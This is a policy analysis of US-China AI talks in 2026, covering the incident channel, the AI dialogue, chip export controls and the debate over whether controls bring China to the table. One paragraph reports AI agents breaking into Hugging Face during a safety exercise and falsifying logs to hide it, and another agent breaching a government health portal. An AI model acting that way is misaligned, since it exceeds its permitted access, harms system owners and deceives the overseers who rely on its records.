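### September 2026: one agreement, two texts

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in Manhattan on 20 September, four days before the presidents' talks at the White House. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He said the first and second AI powers needed more transparency between them, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip controls out of the discussion and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the idea.

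On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue and an incident channel. China published its own list the next day. The quotations and dates below come from Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* is the source for Beijing's view of the terminology.

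| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | risks and benefits of SI | risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | by November | in November 2026 |
| Channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | the two sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

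The commitments match, and the difference in names probably matters little. But the governments had no joint text they could use to settle a disagreement, and Trump claimed they had agreed on terminology, which Beijing declined to confirm. AI is seventh of the eight items in the Chinese list.

Neither text defines "incident". Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report such events, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side, and probably assign technical staff to the work. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, divided incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. Attacks would be much harder to report honestly if the attacker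 worked for the reporting government.

### China drafts controls of its own

Three weeks after the summit, on 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies. According to KSL, an American broadcaster, 23 of them concern AI. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure. It could also restrict exports of models with two trillion or more parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. Two leading Chinese models, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max, have more than two trillion.

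The commerce ministry justified the proposal partly as "ensuring that AI remains under human control". A month later in Shenzhen, Xi used almost the same words about cooperation. Beijing, like Washington, was now presenting a restriction on its rival's access as a safety measure, and outsiders will find it equally hard to separate the safety purpose from the strategic one. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that the ministries said normal international exchanges could continue. But strict final rules could make it harder for the two countries to test each other's models.

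The AI talks did not visibly suffer. In his 10 November speech, Bessent raised the exchange of testing practices and said the dialogue would "guard against shared risks". He still described the incident channel as a plan.

### The rule that took effect on the day of the summit

The US Commerce Department issued its remote-access rule on Monday 16 November, hours before Trump and Bessent left for Asia. The rule took effect when it was published on Thursday 19 November, the day Trump met Xi.

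The rule applies to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of processing performance, a measure US export law uses for chips. Nvidia's H100 scores a little under 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so a provider cannot avoid the rule by dividing the work among several small sites. The department is accepting comments until 18 January 2027 and could still loosen or tighten the terms.

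The timing of the measure depended more on Washington politics than on the AI talks. Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* reports that Bessent had pushed for it for months, against opposition from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other advisers who were wary of commercial warfare. Trump's efforts to court Xi had also delayed it. Then Nvidia lost its chief executive over a scandal involving chip smuggling and suspected Chinese espionage, and Bessent got his way. Trump described the debate to reporters as a choice between not insulting China and doing "what you have to do".

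Beijing objected within a day. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), but neither ministry threatened the AI dialogue.

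Two days later, despite the rule, Xi welcomed Trump warmly, meeting him at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an hour of talks between the two men, who had already met in Beijing and Washington that year.

### Who reported what from Shenzhen?

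The claim of a commitment on military AI comes from Bessent, who said on CNBC on 20 November, the day after the meeting, that the presidents had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The Epoch Times story *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails". Trump also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". His remarks are compatible with Bessent's but don't confirm the commitment on military AI.

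In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account does not mention the military or chips. The two governments had also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, which could still include a military commitment.

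Only one government has described the Shenzhen understanding, and only in speech, whereas in 2024 both governments put the same narrow promise about nuclear weapons in writing. The understanding may soon matter in practice, because US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones.

### Is the incident channel operating?

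By early December 2026, there was no public evidence that anyone had staffed, tested or used the incident channel. After the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times reported that the two sides had agreed only in principle to explore a way of notifying each other, and that its scope and operation remained unclear. That is a weaker commitment than the one in the September texts, in which both governments agreed to establish a channel.

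In Shenzhen, Bessent and He were due to discuss the channel, safety protocols and standards for testing models. Neither government is known to have published any result. That conversation may have been the November exchange that both had promised.

The delay may have little to do with chips. China and the United States also agreed in September to finish a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries "as soon as possible". It was still unfinished in December, and progress had been slow because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Military officers from the two countries still met to discuss crisis communication in Washington on 2–3 November, and safety at sea in Shanghai on 18–20 November, just after the remote-access rule came out.

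The presidents' next chance is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* reported that Trump told Fox News Xi would attend. But on 4 December he said only that China would be represented in some way, according to the Greek outlet MyPortal. Days earlier, on 30 November, China had restricted exports of advanced robots, and hours later three US agencies warned American companies about the risks of doing business there. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that Washington had also announced plans for 20% tariffs on Chinese goods and said it could double them if trade talks collapsed.

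### How far each outcome went

| Outcome | Kind of agreement | Furthest sign of willingness |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | dialogue | carried out once, then lapsed |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | declared commitment | both governments put it in writing; outsiders cannot check compliance |
| AI talks agreed in Beijing, May 2026 | dialogue | carried out in September |
| AI or SI Dialogue, September 2026 | dialogue | both put it in writing; no published result from the November exchange |
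| Incident channel, September 2026 | incident channel | the US offered it and both put it in writing; not known to operate |
| Comparing tests of models, November 2026 | shared testing methods | the US says it expects this |
| Military AI, November 2026 | declared commitment | the US has described it aloud; China has endorsed only human control in general |
| Caps or inspections | verified limits | neither side is known to have made an offer |

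Over four years, the two governments have held talks and made written promises, but no outcome has yet required either to disclose anything it would rather hide. This is what one would expect if disclosure is the main obstacle.

### Do the dates fit any of the three claims?

If containment deters agreement, AI talks should have suffered when Washington tightened the controls. The long gap after December 2024 seems to fit, but a new American president took office during it and began a tariff war, and the gap continued through a year of looser chip rules. When Washington tightened controls in October 2023, May 2024 and November 2026, meetings that were already expected still went ahead. The evidence for deterrence is stronger in the content of the agreements than in the timing of the talks. The Shenzhen understanding was vaguer than the nuclear statement, as we would expect if new pressure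 deters agreement, although a promise about all major military operations would be harder to write down in any circumstances.

In the autumn of 2026, the known offers on AI came from Washington, the side applying the chip controls. If pressure induced agreement, China should have made better offers after each tightening and asked for relief in return. Chinese officials did complain about restrictions in Geneva. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that Beijing was being friendly to Trump to stop a spiral of new controls. If she is right, pressure made Beijing more hospitable and perhaps more patient, but it led to no known new Chinese commitment on AI.

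We can learn little about the talks from the timing of the chip controls, as we would expect if the two were independent. Six events in the table count as steps forward for AI talks: the agreements of November 2023, November 2024, May 2026 and September 2026, the Geneva meeting, and Shenzhen. The most recent change to the controls was a tightening in four of these cases and a loosening in two. A fair coin tossed six times gives at least four heads about a third of the time. Biden also never loosened the controls in any major way, so the three steps taken under him could only have followed a tightening.

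A weak correlation doesn't prove that the controls and the talks are unrelated. Pressure might make Beijing both keener to bargain and more suspicious, and the two effects might cancel out. Diplomacy may also influence the controls. Trump held back the remote-access rule for months partly to protect his relationship with Xi. A researcher who saw calm talks alongside loose controls in the summer of 2026 could easily conclude, wrongly, that the loose controls had produced the calm.

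November 2026 is the most informative episode because a scandal and a cabinet feud, not the AI talks, largely determined when the new pressure came. The presidents met as planned, and China did not withdraw from any AI commitment. This counts against the strongest version of the deterrence claim, that any tightening ends cooperation. But it is not evidence about agreements that would require more of Beijing, and countermeasures could still come.

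### Why else might the talks have revived?

A meeting between the two presidents is the best predictor of progress in US–China talks on AI. The presidents met in person seven times between the first chip controls and the end of November 2026, and five of those meetings produced a step on AI. The exceptions were Bali, two weeks before the release of ChatGPT brought AI onto the presidents' agenda, and Busan, where Xi only mentioned it. The Geneva talks were the only step taken without the presidents, and they carried out what the two had agreed in California.

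Trump and Xi both had reasons to want successful meetings. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called their personal contacts the "most valuable strategic asset" in the relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Trump's party had just lost ground in the midterm elections, and he wanted China to buy more from American farmers. Xi could expect a new US Congress to demand stricter chip controls from January. A modest statement on AI safety gives leaders something to announce at such meetings and requires little of either side.

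This would also explain why the announcements came faster than the work. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. By that standard, the incident channel is the most important development to follow.

**The AI incidents of 2026** explain what the two governments chose to talk about. In April, Anthropic released Mythos, a model whose ability to attack computers alarmed officials in both countries. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Escaped models were no longer hypothetical, and within ten weeks of the Hugging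 Face attack the US proposed an incident channel.

The presidents had agreed to hold AI talks in May, before that attack, so the attack can't have caused the revival, although Mythos may have helped. The known attacks came from American models, which gave Beijing a strong reason to want warnings. It also makes the American offer slightly more impressive, because Washington might well have to send the first warning. The incidents fell far short of a missile crisis. They frightened officials enough to discuss a telephone line, but seven months after Mythos there was no sign that the line had been connected.

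China's rare earths help to explain American restraint. The controls China imposed in October 2025 led within weeks to the Busan meeting, the clearest case in the table of pressure producing a concession. At the Beijing summit, China promised only to "address" American concerns about shortages (Financial News, 2026), so it could still threaten to restrict supplies. This leverage probably delayed new chip controls, but it doesn't explain why the two sides would discuss AI safety.

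The trade truce may explain more, because Bessent and He run both the trade and AI talks, and the September summit settled both. Both sides were stabilising the relationship for economic reasons, and the AI dialogue could be a by-product of that, much as the military contacts were. In that case, the dialogue should falter if the truce collapses in January 2027, whereas it should continue if fear of AI sustains it.

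Some Americans have a less cooperative motive for talking. Jeannette Chu, a former US diplomat in Beijing, told an Asia Society audience that dialogue lets Washington see where China is going with AI and where it is vulnerable. Chinese officials can presumably learn about American vulnerabilities too. Both sides may therefore value the dialogue without becoming more willing to limit themselves.

These explanations overlap, and six steps are far too few to separate them. Almost every step involved a presidential meeting, a trade negotiation and some recent change in AI all at once. The record also covers only two American presidents and one Chinese leader, so a habit of Trump's or Xi's could be mistaken for a general pattern in how great powers behave. Leaving the Huawei licences out of the table, or treating the sanctions of May 2026 as the latest pressure, would change the count for the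 same four years.

### Scientists kept meeting

Unofficial exchanges took place even when there were no official talks. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from China and Western countries, met in England in October 2023, the month the United States tightened its chip controls. They met again in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025. The last two meetings fell in the long gap between the Geneva talks and the official dialogue of September 2026. In Beijing, participants proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

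Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run another series of talks on AI and national security since 2019. The participants, who include former officials, have worked on common definitions of AI terms, which any incident channel will need.

These meetings show that chip controls did not cut off contact between experts. They are weaker evidence about governments, because the scientists could not commit anyone and had little to lose by agreeing. Still, Chinese participants probably would not have kept attending if Beijing had objected. The Chinese government's tolerance is therefore a small sign of willingness, and it lasted through the tightest controls.

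## Do chip controls bring China to the table or keep it away?

The talks on AI continued while chip controls tightened and loosened, so the timing doesn't show whether the controls helped. American experts therefore rely on general reasoning to argue the question. In May 2026, the news site Domino Theory found them split between those who thought a safety dialogue needed sustained or tighter controls and those who thought it needed looser ones. Others would rather keep chip controls and safety talks separate.

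### Widen the lead first

Chris McGuire worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House and led its AI policy towards China. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations before the May 2026 summit, he argues that Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. In his view, China will refuse any limit that slows it down as long as it thinks it can catch up.

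He would therefore close every loophole in the controls, let the American lead grow, and confine any talks to safety. A China that was far behind would see American AI as a serious threat, and would accept limits on itself to get even modest limits on the United States. It would also keep its word, because it would expect the United States to use its superior models to catch cheating. The plan relies on reducing what China can gain from racing.

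McGuire's main evidence is the 2024 Geneva meeting, where he says Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chips. He also points out that China has long refused serious arms control with the United States, and that some of its military strategists think Soviet concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet decline.

The nuclear record suggests that a weaker state may refuse an agreement because it would make its weakness permanent. The United States has had far more warheads than China ever since China tested its first bomb in 1964, yet Beijing has not agreed to limit its arsenal. The Soviet Union agreed to limit its missiles in 1972, after it had roughly caught up with the United States.

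McGuire explains why a country far behind would want an agreement, but not why the leading country still would. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins", the Los Angeles Times reported. A president who believes that has little reason to accept limits when his country is two years ahead. He might still want China's help to keep dangerous models from terrorists. But McGuire says both countries already share that interest, so it's unclear why it would take maximum pressure to act on it.

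### Trade controls for a pact

Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council, supported the chip controls in 2023 but now thinks they have failed. In The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk* (2026), he says he had about 30 conversations on AI in eight days on a visit to China, and that people kept bringing up safety before he did. He wouldn't give up the controls for nothing, but he thinks loosening them in exchange for a safety agreement would be "a trade worth considering".

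Mallaby worries mainly about open-weight models, because criminals can download them and remove the safeguards. Many Chinese developers publish such models. He wants both governments to review models before release, much as regulators review medicines, and to stop developers from publishing the dangerous ones. He thinks other countries would have to accept this, because none of them can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology.

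This trade would make joint restraint more rewarding for China by deliberately linking it to chip controls. It might also raise China's trust, since the controls were, as Mallaby told The Wire China, "an act of aggression". In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, he suggested to McGuire that Washington had faced a choice in 2022 between treating China as the main danger and recruiting it to keep AI from terrorists and rogue states, and couldn't expect to do both.

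McGuire replied that the Biden administration had considered this and decided that managing AI jointly with China would be much riskier than keeping a large American advantage. He also argued that if China doesn't want terrorists to have biological weapons either, the United States shouldn't need to give China something in return for its help.

Mallaby's evidence is thin, as he admits. His own Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except speeding up. And if the controls slow China only "a bit", as he says, relief from them may not be worth much to Beijing. A trade could still work if Beijing valued the relief more than Washington did, but Beijing's recent conduct doesn't suggest that. It has allowed only a few Chinese companies to buy capped quantities of Nvidia's H200 chip, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat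 at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

### Keep the talks away from chips

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) reject any exchange of chips for restraint. They think each government should take precautions for its own reasons and use the dialogue to tell the other how, not to negotiate. For example, both might test new models for the ability to break into computers, then compare methods.

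This approach relies on making each side's precautions independent of the other's, so neither can be cheated out of a concession. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons can be read this way, since each country already wanted humans in control. The approach would also leave open-source models alone, apart from joint work on making them more secure, because Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as another attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

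They explain the failure in Geneva differently from McGuire, saying the conversation drifted to trade because American technical experts were meeting with Chinese political officials. If they are right, better-matched delegations might fix the problem without any change in the balance of power.

Events in the autumn of 2026 fit this view. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, who attended the September talks between Bessent and He Lifeng, said nobody had raised export controls there. In November, Thorbecke wrote that the spying scandal at Nvidia had ended the already faint hopes for AI safety cooperation. MacCarthy (2026) disagreed in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, and six days later the presidents reached their understanding in Shenzhen.

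But keeping safety talks separate from the chip controls works best for agreements that require little, since a cap on computing power would overlap with the controls. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that red lines and release restrictions would have to wait until the two sides had built some trust. Separation also requires Beijing's cooperation. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times before the Shenzhen meeting that Chinese officials would "certainly" bring up the controls.

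McGuire agrees that the talks should leave out export controls, but he still wants to use the controls to change what China is willing to accept.

### Are chips still a chokepoint?

Chip controls can serve as pressure or as something to trade only if China badly needs American chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions whether that need will last. Smugglers get round the controls through other countries, developers are finding ways to do more with less computing power, and a country can benefit from AI by using it widely even if its models aren't the best. The comment is about export policy rather than a safety agreement, but it challenges the claim that controls do much to lower China's gains from racing. If they don't, they put little pressure on Beijing and give Washington little to offer in exchange for an agreement.

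An article in Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, goes further, arguing that the gap narrowed during three years of controls and that trying to keep a lead by denying China chips may have sped this up. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. These figures measure popularity, though, and a cheap model can be popular without being the most capable. We also don't know how much further China would have got without the controls.

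McGuire's best reply is that Chinese companies themselves say they are short of computing power. He compares the controls to slowly heating water, because the shortage hurts more every year as each new generation of models needs more chips. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China may not have enough computing power to train a leading model in a reasonable time unless it gets chips from abroad. If Chinese developers are still only months behind by then, he will have a hard time defending the policy.

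Chatham House would have governments control chips and also limit the computing power available for training, restrict large-scale use of finished models and check who rents cloud computing. This combination would be harder to evade, but Beijing might see it as more containment.

### China's complaint about new controls

Beijing objects that new restrictions break promises. Its Commerce and Foreign Ministries both said this about the remote-access rule, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told The Korea Times that Chinese officials see any new control as violating the Busan truce.

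The strongest form of the argument is that new controls days before a summit make any promise of relief harder to believe. Some American experts agree. Triolo wrote that describing Chinese progress as the product of loopholes and theft would make technical talks on safety "harder, not easier". Sarah Beran, who handled China policy on Biden's National Security Council, said in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that fear of being held back makes AI one of the hardest subjects to discuss.

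The best reply is that Beijing protested in November but kept talking. Its position on the older controls also seems to have softened. Former Biden officials say that in Geneva the Chinese side tied progress on AI safety to easing the controls, but by September 2026 it wasn't raising them. Kyle Chan of Brookings attributes the change to growing confidence in Chinese chips. Triolo adds that neither government can risk appearing to concede, so they may be bargaining privately despite their public silence.

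If this reading is right, Beijing has learned to live with the existing controls and mainly resents additions to them.

### How far ahead is the United States?

McGuire put the American lead at eight months in the spring of 2026. Mallaby put it at six months in his interview and at three to six in the podcast. Neither gives a method, so these are informed guesses. McGuire thinks much tighter controls could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months.

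A lead of a given length matters more when progress is fast. McGuire says that AI models double in capability every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead would make the leader's models four times as capable, and a lead of 18 to 24 months would make them roughly 23 to 64 times as capable. This shows why he calls two years "an eternity", though it doesn't mean that the leader's models would be 64 times as dangerous.

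America's lead in chips is much larger than its lead in models. McGuire estimates that China will produce about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. He also says that Huawei's best chip is about five times worse than Nvidia's, and that under Huawei's own plans it will be 17 times worse in two years.

These figures seem to conflict with a forecast from the research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80% of China's AI server market this year. Both can be true, because a large share of a market short of chips may still be a small number of chips. Chinese developers make up part of the shortfall with rented computing, smuggled chips, efficient methods and distillation. The November rule reduces the computing they can rent, so it should be clear in 2027 how much the narrow gap depended on renting.

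| Argument | With a lead of about six months | With a lead of about two years |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum pressure | China can hope to catch up, so it waits | China has more reason to want limits, but the United States has less |
| Controls for a pact | Washington needs China's consent, but relief could erase the lead | Relief is worth more to Beijing, but Washington has less reason to offer it |
| Separate tracks | Both countries have similar dangers and tests to discuss | Washington would be doing most of the teaching |
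| Chatham House's doubts | Stronger, because China has kept up despite the controls | Weaker, because the controls seem to work |
| Chinese objections | The controls look hostile but bearable | The controls look like successful containment |

### Why both sides might wait

A state that is catching up, or a leader that expects to pull further ahead, can expect better terms later and so has a reason not to sign now. Political scientists call the underlying difficulty a *commitment problem*, in which neither side can bind itself to keep an agreement that suits both now but may not suit whichever side is stronger later.

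Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement divides 100 points of advantage according to each country's strength. China could get 30 points today but expects to be stronger in a year and get 40. Each country loses 5 points by waiting, because the danger from AI continues in the meantime. Waiting is therefore worth 35 points to China, so it will refuse anything less today.

If Washington shares this forecast, it expects 60 − 5, or 55, from waiting. It can offer China up to 45 now, so a deal is possible. But if Washington thinks China will fall behind and get only 20 next year, it expects 75 from waiting and will offer no more than 25, so both sides wait. If the danger reduced each side's payoff by 15 instead of 5, China would accept 25 and Washington would offer up to 35, so they could agree despite their different forecasts.

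In this example, disagreement about whether the gap is widening or narrowing blocks the deal. A similar disagreement may exist in reality. MacCarthy says Beijing accepts being behind for a time while Huawei and others improve, whereas McGuire expects the chip shortage to get worse. Tighter controls could help if they convinced Beijing that McGuire was right, but they would also make Washington more confident about waiting.

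Even if both countries accept a deal, it may not last. If China grew stronger, it could threaten to leave unless it got better terms, and Washington would foresee this when deciding whether to sign.

### Who would believe a promise of relief?

Easing chip controls can change China's decision about talks only if Beijing thinks the easing will last, and American chip policy has rarely stayed the same for a year. In January 2026, the administration reopened a route for H200 sales while Congress discussed restricting cloud access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes these as mixed signals.

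Congress could undo a president's promise. The House passed a bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22, and the proposed SAFE Chips Act would lock in existing chip restrictions for 30 months, according to Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft*. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. MacCarthy reports that the House Democratic leader supports the Senate bill's restrictions on technology exports to China, and that the Republican speaker apparently does too.

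Beijing can also consider what happened with Iran. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Trump left that agreement in 2018 and restored the sanctions, although international inspectors had found that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. He called the new policy "maximum pressure", the phrase McGuire now uses for chips. Iran responded by enriching more uranium, and there was no new agreement when Trump left office in 2021.

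The same unreliability weakens threats, because China has less to fear from tighter controls that the next presidential summit may reverse. For pressure to work, China must also be able to relieve it by changing its behavior. In *alesziegler's quick takes*, an Effective Altruism Forum user argues that the Biden-era chip controls undermined a country's incentive to behave well because they didn't punish any particular misconduct.

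### Which controls could Washington trade?

At least some American export controls can be traded, since in Busan the United States suspended its rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. American officials still say that export controls are not up for negotiation. Greer said Washington had taken all those that are "national security issues" off the table in September.

The forms of relief differ in how easily Washington could withdraw them. In the podcast with Mallaby, McGuire said that an American cloud provider could cut off Chinese customers at once, whereas a halt to chip sales would take a few years to have its full effect. The last column of this table is a judgement based on Beijing's behaviour so far.

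| Possible relief | How fast Washington could reverse it | Likely appeal to Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips in foreign data centres | almost at once | useful now, but leaves China dependent |
| Buying advanced chips | slowly, since delivered chips keep working | moderate, as Beijing has itself capped H200 purchases |
| Buying chipmaking tools | hardly at all, apart from parts and servicing | high, because they help China make its own chips |
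| No new controls | at once | high, as Chinese officials think the truce already promised it |

The relief that is safest for Washington to offer, access to chips that it can later cut off, is often the least attractive to Beijing. MacCarthy says China's authorities don't want to rely on American chips because the United States could exploit that dependence whenever it liked.

Rented computing is still the most practical thing to trade. Mallaby objected that providers couldn't cut off Chinese customers if they didn't know which ones were Chinese. The November 2026 rule addresses this by making overseas data centres identify their users and get licences. Washington meant the rule as a restriction, but the licences also let it grant access in small amounts and withdraw it. For example, once China had explained how it tested a particular model, Washington could license a fixed amount of computing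 for six months, then renew the licence after the next exchange.

### Would relief add to the danger?

More computing power would help Chinese developers build stronger models, including ones that could attack computers or escape control. Many of these developers publish their models, so criminals would get stronger ones too. Easing chip controls in exchange for only an incident channel could therefore leave both countries less safe. Mallaby's trade avoids this only if the agreement stops the release of dangerous models.

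A closer race could also make both sides careless. According to Domino Theory, Anthropic argued in a May 2026 memo that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would release products faster and spend less time on safety, and governments would become reluctant to regulate. This fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that rivals may compete harder when they discover they are close. However, Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from tighter controls.

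Denying China chips also carries risks. A shortage rewards Chinese companies for finding ways to build capable AI with fewer chips. Once they publish those methods, people with modest computers can use them too, and McGuire himself worries about a small open model that could do serious harm while running on someone's own machine. Another article in Lawfare argues that controls make Chinese firms more dependent on state resources, which gives them more reason to follow Beijing's priorities.

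Easing chip controls would be least risky if it came after a commitment from China and could be reversed. A freeze on new controls would add little direct risk, because it would give China no chips it couldn't already get. But it would leave known loopholes open, and these matter more as models improve.

### Preparing while mistrust lasts

RAND's *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) sets aside whether China is willing to cooperate now. According to a summary on the discussion site Society Speaks, it assumes that the United States benefits from keeping future engagement with China possible, and it proposes five lines of effort for doing so. Such a plan is meant to have the groundwork ready in case something else changes the two governments' minds. It doesn't itself try to lower China's gains from racing, raise its trust or remove linkage.

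That makes it compatible with almost every position on chips. McGuire dismisses waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis as a gamble on disaster, but such a crisis could come anyway. Governments that had already agreed on definitions and ways of checking compliance could then act before the fear wore off.

The Institute for Progress similarly wants Washington to use the AI dialogue to work out joint guidelines for the risks of rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures, which would give the United States the option of a stronger agreement later. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that carrying out such an agreement also requires agencies that can test models and define thresholds. Without them, it says, a leader's approval "produces a channel rather than a process". The United States has the added problem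 that many senior officials change every four years.

Unofficial meetings have already helped the two countries prepare for official diplomacy. Beran says that after China cut off military talks in 2022, American officials used private conferences to suggest ways to resume them, then negotiated formally on those ideas. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in unofficial talks on military AI, told KPBS that the 2024 nuclear statement was possible only because of years of such discussions.

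Some preparations wouldn't need Beijing's consent. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* proposes that a neutral body set standards for testing models for dangers such as cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of human control. The United States could then bar websites and cloud companies from hosting foreign open models that hadn't passed. China might call that another restriction, but the rule would apply to American models too, as Yuyuantantian demanded in August 2026.
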